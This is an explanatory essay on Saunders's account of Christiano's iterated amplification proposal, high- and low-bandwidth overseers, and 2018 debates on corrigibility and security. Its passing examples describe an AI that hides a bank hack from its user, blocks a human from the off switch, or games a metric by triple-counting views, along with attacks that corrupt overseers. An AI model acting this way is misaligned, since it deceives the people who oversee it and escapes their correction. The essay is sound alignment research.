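# William Saunders on Iterated Amplification: Its Claims and Its Two Kinds of Overseer

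## Iterated amplification in early 2018 and what Saunders says it claims

William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) is an essay about iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal for training AI systems that stay helpful to people as the systems become more capable. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed IDA and developed it in blog posts over several years. Saunders worked at Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments relevant to IDA, and later worked on OpenAI's alignment team, according to METR's staff profile *William Saunders*.

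Saunders wrote for people who already knew the outline of IDA but who he thought might be misjudging it. They might take the phrase "approach to AI alignment" to mean a recipe for a superintelligence that safely solves every problem, when Christiano was offering much less. They might also confuse two versions of the person supervising the training, one who reads freely and one who is allowed to read only very small inputs. Saunders had mostly assumed the first version himself, but he changed his mind after reading Christiano's newer posts and the comments on them, especially those of Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the proposal. He warned that his account of Christiano's claims was his own interpretation and might be mistaken.

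### The loop

A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. People can often supply one by demonstrating a task or judging the result. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Dario Amodei described tasks too large for anyone to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a transit system or managing every detail of a big network's security. IDA is meant to build a signal for these large tasks from signals for small ones.

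Iterated amplification begins with an overseer, the person whose judgement defines what the AI should do. The overseer trains a first model on small tasks that a person can handle. In the amplification step, the overseer takes on a harder task with many copies of that model as assistants, hands out the parts and combines the answers. The group can do more than the overseer alone, but it is slow and uses a lot of computation, because a single answer may take many calls to the assistants. In the distillation step, developers train a single new model to produce directly what the group would have produced. That model becomes the assistant in the next round, and the overseer moves on to harder tasks.

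Suppose an overseer is asked "How should we defend this network?", a question adapted from an example that OpenAI used. The overseer cannot answer it in one step, so the overseer asks one assistant about attacks on the servers and another about attacks on the routers, then gives both answers to a third and asks how the attacks might interact. The overseer uses the three replies to write a defence plan. The original question and the plan form one training example. After many such examples, the distilled model should answer the question without the intermediate steps, and in the next round defending the network can be a small part of a larger task.

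In theory, the group can grow quickly. Suppose the overseer consults two assistants per round, distillation copies the group perfectly, and the first assistants contribute nothing. The first distilled model then does the work of one person. The second does the work of one person plus two copies of the first model, or 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 people, and the third does the work of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. After n rounds, the model does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is slightly more than a million after twenty rounds.

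In practice, each distillation would lose something. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), written after many rounds of clarification with Christiano, compares the procedure to taking two steps forward and one step back. Each new model should be stronger than the old one but much weaker than the amplified group that trains it. This gap matters for safety because the group has to be able to detect deception by the new model. Zhu also clarifies that imitation is only the start of the new model's training. Most of the assurance about its motives would come from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified group rewards the model, questions it about its reasons, and examines those reasons thoroughly at random intervals. Thorough examination every time would take too many resources, so the scheme relies on heavy penalties when an examination finds subversion. It also relies on the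 model's stated reasons matching its actual reasoning, which Zhu concedes nothing guarantees.

All of this assumes task decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. OpenAI assumed that a person given a piece of a task can identify clear smaller components of it, and that a person can do the very smallest pieces, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The network example meets both conditions fairly easily. In 2018, nobody had much data on whether most valuable tasks do.

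### HCH and corrigibility

HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised version of the amplified group. Christiano imagines a person called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree of any depth. The tree accomplishes something only when each copy sends down questions easier than the one it received. Copies that forward a question unchanged will forward it forever. Zhu adds that by mid-2018 Christiano used the name for a stronger variant in which the copies can also message one another and share an external memory.

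Saunders uses HCH to bound what IDA could accomplish. IDA is meant to produce an agent that does what the overseer would want, and repeated amplification defines what that is. HCH, in which a person can delegate to copies of themselves, is the ideal case of that repetition. If the HCH tree could not solve a problem, there is little reason to expect that a model trained to approximate it could. The bound is rough, though. Zhu points out that no agent in the process ever thinks the way an HCH tree does, and that the distilled models are general reinforcement learning agents with no such structure imposed on them. He says he is confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of their thinking, and about what that implies for their abilities.

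Another worry is that after a hundred layers of delegation, a well-meaning assistant may have a badly distorted idea of what the operator cares about. Christiano therefore aims for corrigibility, which he thinks survives copying better than values do. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of their resources. Even with a poor model of the overseer, such an agent can predict that the overseer wants the off button to work, dislikes being lied to, and would like the agent's model to improve. Christiano pictures the agent walking along the bottom of a ravine, where others picture a balance beam, because it has reason to repair its own errors.

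This argument rests on intuition, as Christiano acknowledged. He thought there was about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and that would matter in analysing AI systems. He also granted that an agent that has to learn corrigibility can fail to learn it reliably, so corrigibility does not protect against that kind of failure. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be unlearnable or fragile.

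### What the approach claims

Saunders says the approach aims only to build an agent as capable as some known unaligned machine learning algorithm. If developers have a training method that yields a powerful agent with the wrong motives, IDA should give them an agent of similar ability with better motives, at a "reasonable" extra training cost. Saunders doesn't quantify "reasonable". Christiano's standard in 2017 was that the share of resources going to alignment research and running costs should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful.

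Saunders then lists five things that Christiano does not claim for the finished agent. He barely comments on them and refers readers to Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), published the same month. There Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". To show that this definition is about motive, he compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

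Under this definition, an aligned agent can misunderstand its operator's commands or values and act on that misunderstanding. Saunders says this is one of the things Christiano does not rule out. Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes to the store for apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. He counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI is trying to do "what H wants", even though it is mistaken about what that is. An aligned AI would also consider asking H first, weighing the importance of the decision against the nuisance of the interruption, and it could misjudge that too.

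Christiano also doesn't claim that the agent will never take a catastrophic action. A well-meaning assistant with imperfect knowledge of the world can miss a dangerous side effect, or may foresee it but not realise that H would object.

Christiano did want more than good intentions, and around the same time he proposed two guarantees as the minimum that alignment research should deliver. The performance guarantee is that the AI behaves well in the average case, and the control guarantee is that it behaves reasonably even in the worst case. The control guarantee seems weaker than the promise that Saunders says Christiano does not make, although the two sound alike. It rules out an AI that reacts to an unusual input by working against its operator, but not necessarily one that causes a disaster through ignorance.

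Christiano hoped both guarantees would carry over from one round of IDA to the next: if the amplified group has them, the model distilled from it should too. This could fail because the group must notice and penalise any bad behaviour that training introduces into the new model, and a group that performs well only on average may overlook rare or well-hidden cases. The group's own good behaviour in the worst case does not help much, since behaving well is a different skill from detecting bad behaviour in another model.

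Another of the five disclaimers is that the agent might be unable to design successors or improve itself safely. Christiano says that an aligned assistant may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This fits a little awkwardly with *Corrigibility*, where he expected corrigible systems to want corrigible successors and drew some optimism from that, though an agent can want a safe successor and still fail to build one. IDA does produce a new model every round, but an amplified overseer checks the result. An agent that rebuilt itself after training would not necessarily have such an overseer.

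The last two disclaimers are that the agent may not be able to directly solve every problem a human can, and that it will not be more capable than an unaligned competitor. Both follow from using a known algorithm as the benchmark. If that algorithm is bad at something people do well, an aligned agent that only matches the algorithm will be bad at it too. Parity is still a demanding goal, and it matters because if the safe method produced clearly weaker systems, the strongest systems would tend to come from whoever accepted the most risk.

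### Zhu's account, and what success would leave undone

Saunders was interpreting Christiano's views from the outside, so Zhu's FAQ, which appeared about three months later, is a useful check. Zhu reports that Christiano had no major disagreements with the FAQ and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views. Christiano had asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts. The FAQ is not wholly independent of Saunders's essay, since it refers readers to the essay on one of the open problems.

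The two accounts agree on the main points. Zhu says the goal is assistants that are competitive with unaligned alternatives and only try to help their operators, never to kill or manipulate them. He calls these assistants "arbitrarily powerful", which sounds more ambitious than Saunders's version. The two descriptions are compatible if the method keeps pace with unaligned algorithms however much they improve, which was Christiano's aim for it.

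Zhu's view of catastrophe is close to Saunders's. If an AI tries very hard to avoid disasters, Zhu thinks whether it succeeds is more a question of capability than of alignment. He considers the objection that many subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe, and replies that human mistakes might do the same. This is a fair description of the aim but weaker as reassurance, because an AI could make far more decisions than people do, and its errors could all lean in the same direction.

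Saunders's disclaimers describe ways the agent itself might fall short, whereas Zhu's non-goals are jobs that nobody should expect it to do alone: preventing nuclear war or evil dictatorships, making centuries' worth of philosophical progress, negotiating with distant superintelligences, and solving the "value specification problem", roughly the problem of stating exactly what an AI should value. The assistants could still help people with these jobs. Zhu suggests that a thousand competent people working for ten years could make substantial progress on preventing nuclear war, and that an AI assistant might deliver similar benefits faster and at much lower cost.

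Some harms would remain possible even with assistants that worked as intended. An assistant could lead its operator to a drastic and false conclusion through reasoning the operator approved of at every step. Zhu considers this potentially severe but says that Christiano's agenda does not aim to prevent it, since a very capable human adviser could do the same. Definitions of success based on outcomes are harder to satisfy. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith bases his definition on avoiding a loss of human control and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. An AI with the right motives could fail on either count by making a bad enough mistake.

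The approach would also leave political questions open. In Zhu's hopeful scenario, two countries in an arms race both build their AI this way, and the systems help them negotiate a treaty. Researchers then use the years of peace to solve the foundational problems and build a provably safe self-improving AI, work that the approach itself leaves undone, according to Saunders's disclaimer about successors. In the darker scenario, the countries go to war and the side with the more powerful AI sets up a world government. Zhu accepts that the approach could lead to this outcome, or to a world run by people too philosophically incompetent to make much of the future, but argues that either is better than extinction.

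## The high-bandwidth and the low-bandwidth overseer

How much the overseer is allowed to read affects both what the system can do and how easily someone could turn it against its operator. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders describes a "high-bandwidth" and a "low-bandwidth" overseer, which he draws from different parts of Christiano's writing.

### An overseer who reads freely

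A high-bandwidth overseer is a human who receives an input and has a set time, between 15 minutes and a day, to deal with it. In that time the overseer may read as much of the input as they can, along with whatever the assistants send back. Requests can be in ordinary language and about anything. The main requirement is that the overseer is trying to help.

As a test, Saunders asks whether someone could solve a maths problem from a textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and who each get only 15 minutes with the book. If the problem asks for a proof about "compact" sets, the overseer could ask one helper what "compact" means and another to find a similar worked example. The first helper finds a definition that depends on two more unfamiliar terms, and delegates those in turn. Looking things up this way is fairly easy, but choosing which theorem to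 use is harder because it usually takes a feel for the chapter that nobody in the group has time to acquire.

Readers had a good reason to picture this overseer, since Christiano began with something like it. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai recalls that in March 2016 he described the first agent to Christiano as an uploaded human mind with one day to think, and Christiano did not object. Christiano came up with a stricter scheme that October, and Dai suspected that even people who understood the change still had intuitions from the old version.

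### Why more copies do not stop an attack

Christiano wanted something stricter because of attacks, which are sequences of messages that make an agent stop cooperating with the other party in the conversation. Saunders's examples include a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, and a human version of the adversarial examples that make image classifiers fail.

Extra copies help against random failures. Christiano imagines having an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. If three copies of him vote on every decision and fail independently, the vote goes wrong only if at least two have the urge on the same day, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Under attack, the copies no longer fail independently, because a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will also persuade the others.

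Large groups are also more vulnerable when every copy reads freely. At a failure rate of one in a million per day, a tree of a million copies has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure on a given day. Saunders fears that the corrupted copy would then spread the attack, since other copies read what it writes. An adversary could also plant an attack in the original input.

Security amplification is Christiano's name for combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He hopes that the simplest attack on an individual is more complex than the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to split further. If so, the group can keep splitting a question until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, so that people read only safe pieces. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than an attack on one person. Developers could build a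 group out of such groups to make the simplest attack more complex again, and repeat this until no attack of feasible complexity was left.

This argument needs a way to split questions and a definition of complexity. It also needs support for three claims: that splitting makes questions simpler, that the simplest questions are safe, and that a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible.

### Splitting a question without reading it

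The argument fails if someone has to read a dangerous question to split it. Saunders therefore defines a low-bandwidth overseer as one that may read only inputs from a finite set, called the input set. This limit covers the original question and the results of subquestions. The overseer can pass anything else to other copies of itself unread.

Christiano's method for doing this is meta-execution, in which no single agent has to consider anything as complex as the question. Messages consist of text and pointers, and each pointer stands for another message or for an agent. An agent who receives a message sees the text but not what the pointers stand for. The agent can open a pointer, create a new agent, send someone a question, or finish by replying. Looking at a message or sending one uses one unit of a fixed budget, and an agent who asks a question must send part of their budget with it.

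One of Christiano's examples is the question "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", where [a] is a pointer. Suppose [a] points to a forty-page account of a stock-market crash, with a threat to the reader on page 12. A high-bandwidth overseer might start reading the account, but a low-bandwidth overseer asks another agent "when did [a] happen?" without opening it. The reply can come back as a second pointer, [b], and the overseer can then ask whether [b] is earlier than 1930 and read only a "yes" or "no". The agent finding the date works under the same limit, so it asks other agents about sections of [a], and they ask about sentences and then words. Together, the agents read every word that matters without any one of them reading the whole threat.

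This treatment works better for threats than for bad arguments. Christiano also considered arguments that are more convincing than they should be. The group must at some point judge whether such an argument is right, and he suggested doing so in the abstract, through questions such as "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" He was unsure whether people could evaluate arguments this way, and he could not rule out a false argument that stays convincing however abstractly they look at it. He later wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

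A group of agents may be open to attack even if no single agent ever reads the attack. Eric Langlois raised this objection in reply to Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Langlois argued that agents who pass messages to one another can, in principle, carry out any computation. An input could then work as a program, which the group would run step by step while each agent did something harmless. Hackers already take over software in a similar way, by controlling only the order in which pieces of its existing code run. Saunders added that small inputs might make matters worse, because agents who see only fragments may find it harder to notice a malicious input. Christiano awarded Langlois $3,000. The objection is to the claim that a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible, and making the pieces smaller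 does not answer it.

### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

Christiano's definition of complexity starts with an imaginary procedure for picking questions at random. The procedure draws on every strategy he might use that isn't actively malicious, such as typing random characters or asking about an event in his life. Half the time, it first picks some other random question and then outputs one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability that the procedure outputs question Q, then the complexity of Q is

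k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. A long question can have low complexity if it is common.

Now suppose that every question splits into N subquestions. A subquestion Q′, such as "when did [a] happen?", can come from many different parents. It might come from the question about the Great Depression, or from "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Call the possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The procedure takes the subquestion route half the time, reaches parent Qᵢ with probability μ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ out of the N subquestions with probability 1/N. The other strategies can only add to this, so

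μ(Q′) > (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

So Q′ is simpler than its actual parent if that parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all possible parents. Someone who saw only the subquestion should then have little chance of guessing its parent. If N is 16, the chance must be no more than 1 in 32, so the subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

For example, suppose that 64 parents are possible and each has a complexity of 40 bits. Their combined probability is 2⁻³⁴, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the subquestion has a complexity of less than 39 bits and the split has made progress. With only eight possible parents, the limit is 42 bits, so the subquestion isn't guaranteed to be simpler than its parent. A subquestion as specific as "did [a] make American banks fail in 1930?" could have this problem, because few parents could have produced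 it. It might still be simpler than its parent if one of the other strategies often produces it.

Christiano wrote of this definition that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use" and expected that someone could do better. He thought a better version would require, roughly, that any small group of questions be linked, as questions and subquestions, mostly to questions outside the group. Otherwise, splitting could keep leading back to the same few questions. The calculation therefore shows how splitting could reduce complexity, but not that people can split the questions they care about in this way.

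### How much the overseer could read

To judge whether simple questions are safe, Christiano asked how many random questions someone would have to draw before finding one that worked as an attack on a careful target. His example of such a target was an AI researcher who knew about every issue that anyone had thought of. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰. He did not know where between those two numbers attacks would start to appear.

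These figures are intuitions, but Christiano thought that red teams, people who deliberately look for failures, could test the lower one. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He suspected that even a little searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random drawing. A year of the team's work would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. Matching 10⁸ random questions would take the team five years at the low end and a few weeks at the high end. Matching 10³⁰ would take about 5 × 10²⁰ years even at the high end.

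Saunders converted the two numbers into amounts of text and image. Choosing one item from a set of 10⁸ takes about 26.6 bits, and choosing one from 10³⁰ takes about 99.7. Dividing these by the number of bits in each pixel, letter or word gives the size of message that fits.

| Type of message | Bits per unit | Saunders's range | Recomputed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in a 4-bit greyscale image | 4 | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24 |
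| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 21 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Words of typical English | 2.6 (implied by his range) | 10 to 38 | 5 to 18, at 5.5 bits a word |

Most of his figures are correct, but his range of 10 to 38 words for typical English looks too high. It is right only if each word carries about 2.6 bits. A common rough estimate for English is one bit per character, or about 5.5 bits for an average word and the space after it. At that rate, the set that Christiano thought was probably safe would allow about five words of ordinary prose.

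### From common questions to a finite set

Christiano and Saunders described slightly different limits. Christiano's 10⁸ is a number of random draws. He also described an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries, which is ten times the number he felt safe about. Saunders defined a finite set of inputs and illustrated it mostly with arbitrary strings and pixels.

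Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more. A cap on complexity therefore produces a finite set, but it contains the most probable questions, which are not necessarily the shortest. There are about 12 million strings of five lowercase letters, nearly all of them gibberish of little use to an overseer. A set of common questions could leave these out and make room for whole sentences.

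In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano imagined asking an overseer to list a plausible meaning for the expression "something you design for the present". The request is 13 words long, but the first seven are a fixed template that would add almost no complexity. The other six carry about 33 bits at 5.5 bits each, so the input set would need roughly 10¹⁰ such requests. That is more than the 10⁸ he felt safe about, but far less than 10³⁰. He offered the example to show that a human could do useful work on inputs small enough to be safe. Saunders's strings and pixels therefore make the overseer look more limited than Christiano's proposal requires.

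However, Saunders's version allows a stronger safety check. If developers fix a set of 10⁸ messages in advance, they can in principle show the overseer every one. Random testing gives less assurance, because 10⁸ draws have about a 37% chance of missing any particular question whose probability is 10⁻⁸, and an attacker who knew of that question would send it. To get the stronger check with common questions, developers would have to write down a list of them and reject any question not on it.

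Saunders also inferred, though Christiano had not said so outright, that a high-bandwidth overseer would probably become misaligned after some number of rounds. When Christiano announced the results of *Prize for probable problems*, he gave Saunders $2,000 for clearly explaining a "design constraint" that would make people less optimistic about the scheme, and he classed the essay as clarification rather than a new observation. This suggests that he saw restricted inputs as part of the plan, but it doesn't show that he expected high-bandwidth overseers to become misaligned. Saunders noted that Christiano thought other techniques might secure the final model even if its overseer was insecure.

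### Replacing the human with a table

Once the input set is finite, the system no longer needs a human while it runs. Developers could show the human every possible message, record the responses in a lookup table and use the table instead. If the human sometimes answers the same message differently, the developers could show each message several times and record how often the human gives each response. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 questions a year, going through 10⁸ messages once would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible.

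The replacement works only if the limit covers everything a copy has read before it responds. A copy that reads a question from a set of 10⁸ and then a reply from the same set could be in any of 10¹⁶ situations, and the table would need an entry for each. After three replies the number is 10³², which is larger than the size Christiano considered probably unsafe. Long pieces of work would therefore have to pass through many fresh copies, each reading very little.

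Dai asked why anyone would use people at all under these conditions. He argued that overseers who can't draw on their ordinary understanding of a whole situation become "human transistors" carrying out a mechanical procedure, which programmers could write directly. Christiano answered mainly that the procedure might be far too slow to run as written, and that amplification could turn it into something competitive. He also thought that people would have much more expressive power than hand-written code, even with rather small inputs. Saunders thought it would be easier to give a person instructions in ordinary language than to write a formal algorithm, though harder to verify the result. The table is compatible with all of these benefits, because it can record the responses of people who prepared for as long as they liked.

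A table can also support complicated behaviour. A computer processor can run very large programs by using a small, fixed set of instructions many times, and Christiano hoped for something similar from a table of human responses. The open question, called universality, is whether enough copies of such a limited reasoner could together reach any level of reasoning. He thought that if humans are universal, a sufficient set of questions must exist, because it could include every question a person can articulate in a lifetime. He thought finding a small set would require a better understanding of intelligence.

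Saunders used the table to judge what to expect from the low-bandwidth version. If an amplified lookup table could not do a task, neither could an amplified low-bandwidth overseer. Using a real person makes no difference, because the person's knowledge can affect the system only through their responses to messages in the set.

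## Saunders's open questions and the replies of 2018 to 2020

A high-bandwidth overseer can use judgement while the system runs. A competent person who reads a good summary of a decision might choose well without any explicit theory of decisions. A low-bandwidth overseer can use much less judgement, because developers have to check its responses in advance. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders therefore listed three problems that researchers would have to solve before starting low-bandwidth IDA. They would need to find a capable and corrigible way to split tasks into tiny pieces, define corrigibility precisely enough to judge any given split, and understand metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, well enough to write the method down.

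### Abilities that people cannot take apart

Wei Dai gave translation as an example of an ability that is hard to split up. Bilingual people cannot state most of what they know about their languages, and they can use that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence. If nobody in the group sees one, the group loses that knowledge. Christiano accepted this loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He hoped it could compensate by learning to use outside sources safely, including human translators. He granted that this would not remove the security problem, but thought it might separate that problem from the problem of training the agent.

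In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai asked for a worked example, using a sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's procedure tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it finds the plausible meanings of each half by the same method, then works out what each pair of meanings would mean together and how plausible the result is. This finds the literal meaning, but Christiano was not sure it would find Dai's other reading, that the children merely tended to be restless, without a very large database search or a deliberate search through nearby meanings.

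The procedure replaces the translator's skill with explicit linguistics, which may be harder to learn than translation itself. A commenter pointed out that machine learning systems could already translate, but none, as far as the commenter knew, could learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. Another example was predicting a property of a molecule, which a neural network might learn to do directly, while a group that split the task up might have to simulate quantum mechanics, or even discover it first.

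Christiano agreed that, in general, the whole set of subtasks can't be much harder to learn than the task itself. He replied that the group would need only the structure that lets the ordinary algorithm make its prediction, not quantum mechanics. Sometimes that structure would be a pattern that works without anyone knowing why, and the group would then need a separate argument that the pattern was safe to use. This is a large concession because the scheme is meant to match unaligned algorithms, and much of their success may come from such patterns.

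Christiano was more confident about images. In a game inspired by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this with a simpler claim, for example that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at 60 degrees. If their disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano played three rounds and concluded that the honest debater could win quite easily. An amplified group could follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat.

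A commenter replied with photographs of two people who look alike. Someone who knows both people can tell them apart reliably without being able to say how, so the honest debater has no intermediate claims to connect "this is Anna" to the pixels. The group might still find a measurement that separates the faces by searching through many labelled photographs, and Saunders expected such searches to recover some lost performance. But the group would then be learning from data, much as an ordinary algorithm does, and would make little use of the overseer's ability to recognise faces. Three rounds of the game support Christiano's claim only for things whose parts people can name.

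### Dai's dilemma

Dai's main worry was that corrigibility might be like translation. When he tried to observe himself being helpful, he found that he built a model of the other person, used it to work out what the request meant, and then balanced the request against the person's values and the need to keep them in control. He could not fully explain any of these steps. The overseer would therefore lose much of its common sense if requests were split into small pieces. It would take ambiguous language too literally, often without noticing the ambiguity.

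The alternative is to let the overseer learn from large pieces, which may contain an attack. Dai argued that outside teachers do not help, because the system faces the same choice with them. If it consults people in large pieces, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but if it uses small pieces, it misses what they know. He saw no clear way for a system to learn corrigibility safely.

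Part of this disagreement was about the meaning of "corrigibility". Suppose a user asks an AI to make some money and it hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Dai counted this as a failure of corrigibility. Christiano called it a failure of competence, and said the AI would be incorrigible if, for instance, it hid the hack because it knew the user would correct it. Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood Christiano's use of the term. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

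Christiano hoped to start with a small core of reasoning that is bad at modelling people but does not work against them, and that gets better at modelling them as it is amplified. This answers the claim that small pieces must make the system incorrigible. It does not show that the system would come to understand people well enough to be useful. Dai then asked whether such a system could attract users and protect their interests against competing AIs.

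Saunders thought the restriction left more room for preparation than Dai allowed. Overseers could study AI safety for as long as they liked before starting work. They could also follow an "overseer's manual" explaining how small questions go wrong, and practise on questions that testers had designed to trip them up. He described the trade-off as one between "intent corrigibility", which means that the system does not deliberately aim for bad outcomes, and "consequence corrigibility", which means that its actions leave people in control. He thought tight limits might secure the first but leave the system too incompetent for the second, while looser limits might secure the second but not the first. He was unsure whether any setting in between gave enough of both.

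### A bad question about values

Even well-meaning overseers can split a question badly. In an example Saunders takes from Christiano, the overseer splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into two sensible-sounding questions, "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The answer to the first will be an approximation. The agent that receives the second question then searches for the action that scores highest on that approximation, which may be one the user would hate.

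*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives a similar example about a business, in which nobody means any harm. An operator wants YouTube to earn more revenue, one group of agents suggests increasing views as a subgoal, and another group achieves this by counting every view three times.

Christiano suggested a different second question, which presents the answer to the first, V, as only a best guess about the user's values and asks what to do given that guess. This gives the agent a reason to ask the user whether V is right, which it would not have if it simply maximised V. Christiano thought even trivial requests needed the same care. An overseer who asks for the fastest way to make toast should also ask for a corrigible way, or at least for the pros and cons of the method. If a plan includes making sure that "this meddlesome human" can't interfere, the agent should notice that the step is bad.

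Low bandwidth makes that harder. Adding "corrigibly" to every question uses little of the input limit. But recognising a bad step can require knowing its purpose, and an agent that sees only a five-word fragment of the plan may not know it. "Lock the kitchen door", for instance, could be a fire precaution or a way to keep the user from the off switch.

Saunders and Dai had both misread Christiano's original example, which suggests how much the second prerequisite, a precise definition, was needed. Christiano said in the same discussion that he had no simple definition of corrigibility and did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. In *Prize for probable problems*, he listed ways the scheme might fail, including that corrigibility is incoherent, that it is too hard to learn, and that amplification does not preserve it. Without a definition, a team could test a split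 on examples but could not show that it was safe in general.

### Writing down how to do philosophy

Saunders's third prerequisite concerns questions that have no agreed method for answering them. A low-bandwidth overseer might handle well-defined tasks and still give bad answers about which theory of rational choice an AI should use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was working on such questions directly under the name "highly reliable agent design". Saunders thought low-bandwidth IDA would need a procedure that could produce MIRI's answers given enough computing power. For decision theory, that would mean criteria for a good theory, a range of candidates to search and a starting estimate of how likely each one is to be right. He saw it as an advantage of the approach that this might be easier than finding the right decision theory directly.

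Christiano's view was similar. He expected a small core of reasoning to automate how people answer philosophical questions, without containing the answers. He thought that amplification, if it worked well, was about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understood or a messy one learned from humans. A full written account of philosophical reasoning might therefore not be necessary, although the messy core would be harder to analyse.

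Dai saw two dangers. In the short run, the system would have to improvise a way of learning people's values without the instincts and life experience that people have. In the long run, it would have to replace the improvised method with a better one, and it might do so badly without noticing. Christiano replied that people also start with informal ideas about value and refine them over time, and that the system could admit ignorance or hand the problem to another process. Dai pointed out that knowing when to do this takes philosophical competence too. Christiano was willing to leave some of the long-run problem unsolved. He aimed for an AI that could discuss the risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limits.

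### Weighing the two versions

Saunders set out separate considerations for each kind of overseer. High-bandwidth overseers reason like people, so their solutions should reflect common sense about human motives and contain fewer strange surprises. Developers could build some version of them immediately, and they might replace the hard philosophical problems with hard machine learning problems. Their weakness is security, since a single corrupted copy can corrupt others.

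Saunders supported the low-bandwidth version by citing Christiano's intuition that it could work and his claim that it would scale with any distillation method. But he also argued that it no longer fits the description "AI learns to reason from humans", because people would first have to work out explicit reasoning for the AI to learn from. One commenter objected that people already reason explicitly, for example when they break down a maths problem, and often do better that way. After more thought, the same commenter moved towards a middle position, expecting that the tasks would be "absolutely tiny" and would need enormous amounts of structure.

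Saunders warned readers not to combine the attractions of both versions. Those who found it plausible that a large team of sensible people could do the work should not, in his view, become more confident because Christiano was optimistic. Saunders believed that Christiano's optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version, which has no such team. Saunders became more nervous about the approach after working through the distinction, though he still expected it to yield useful ideas.

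He also wrote that "If high bandwidth oversight fails, then so will low bandwidth oversight." This is true of capability, because a high-bandwidth overseer can choose to read only five words at a time and follow the same manual. With enough copies and time, it can do whatever a low-bandwidth overseer can. (A failed experiment with untrained volunteers would be weaker evidence, because they might have used a poor method.) But the claim is false for security. A high-bandwidth overseer can fail because it reads a threat in a long text, and low-bandwidth oversight is designed so that no overseer has to read such a passage. Saunders probably meant capability, since he was arguing that high-bandwidth experiments such as Ought's could inform the low-bandwidth version.

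### Using one overseer to build the other

A commenter on Saunders's essay proposed using both kinds of overseer. If unaided people are not clever enough to design a low-bandwidth overseer, a high-bandwidth system could design it. That system would process fewer inputs and run for less time than one that had to do everything, so it would have fewer chances to fail. People might also be able to check a design they could not have produced.

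Another commenter objected that if some input corrupts the builder, the builder could hide the same attack in its design and corrupt the people who check it. The reply was that a tree of 10²⁰ copies might be very likely to fail while a tree of 10¹⁵ might not, and that the smaller tree might be enough to produce a good design.

The commenters gave no failure rate, but the following example fits. Suppose five copies vote on every step, and each independently has the one-in-a-million chance of failure that Christiano once imagined for himself. A vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five fail, and the probability of that is about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁷. Over 10¹⁵ votes, the chance of at least one bad result is about 1%. Over 10²⁰ votes, the expected number of bad results is 1,000, so at least one is practically certain.

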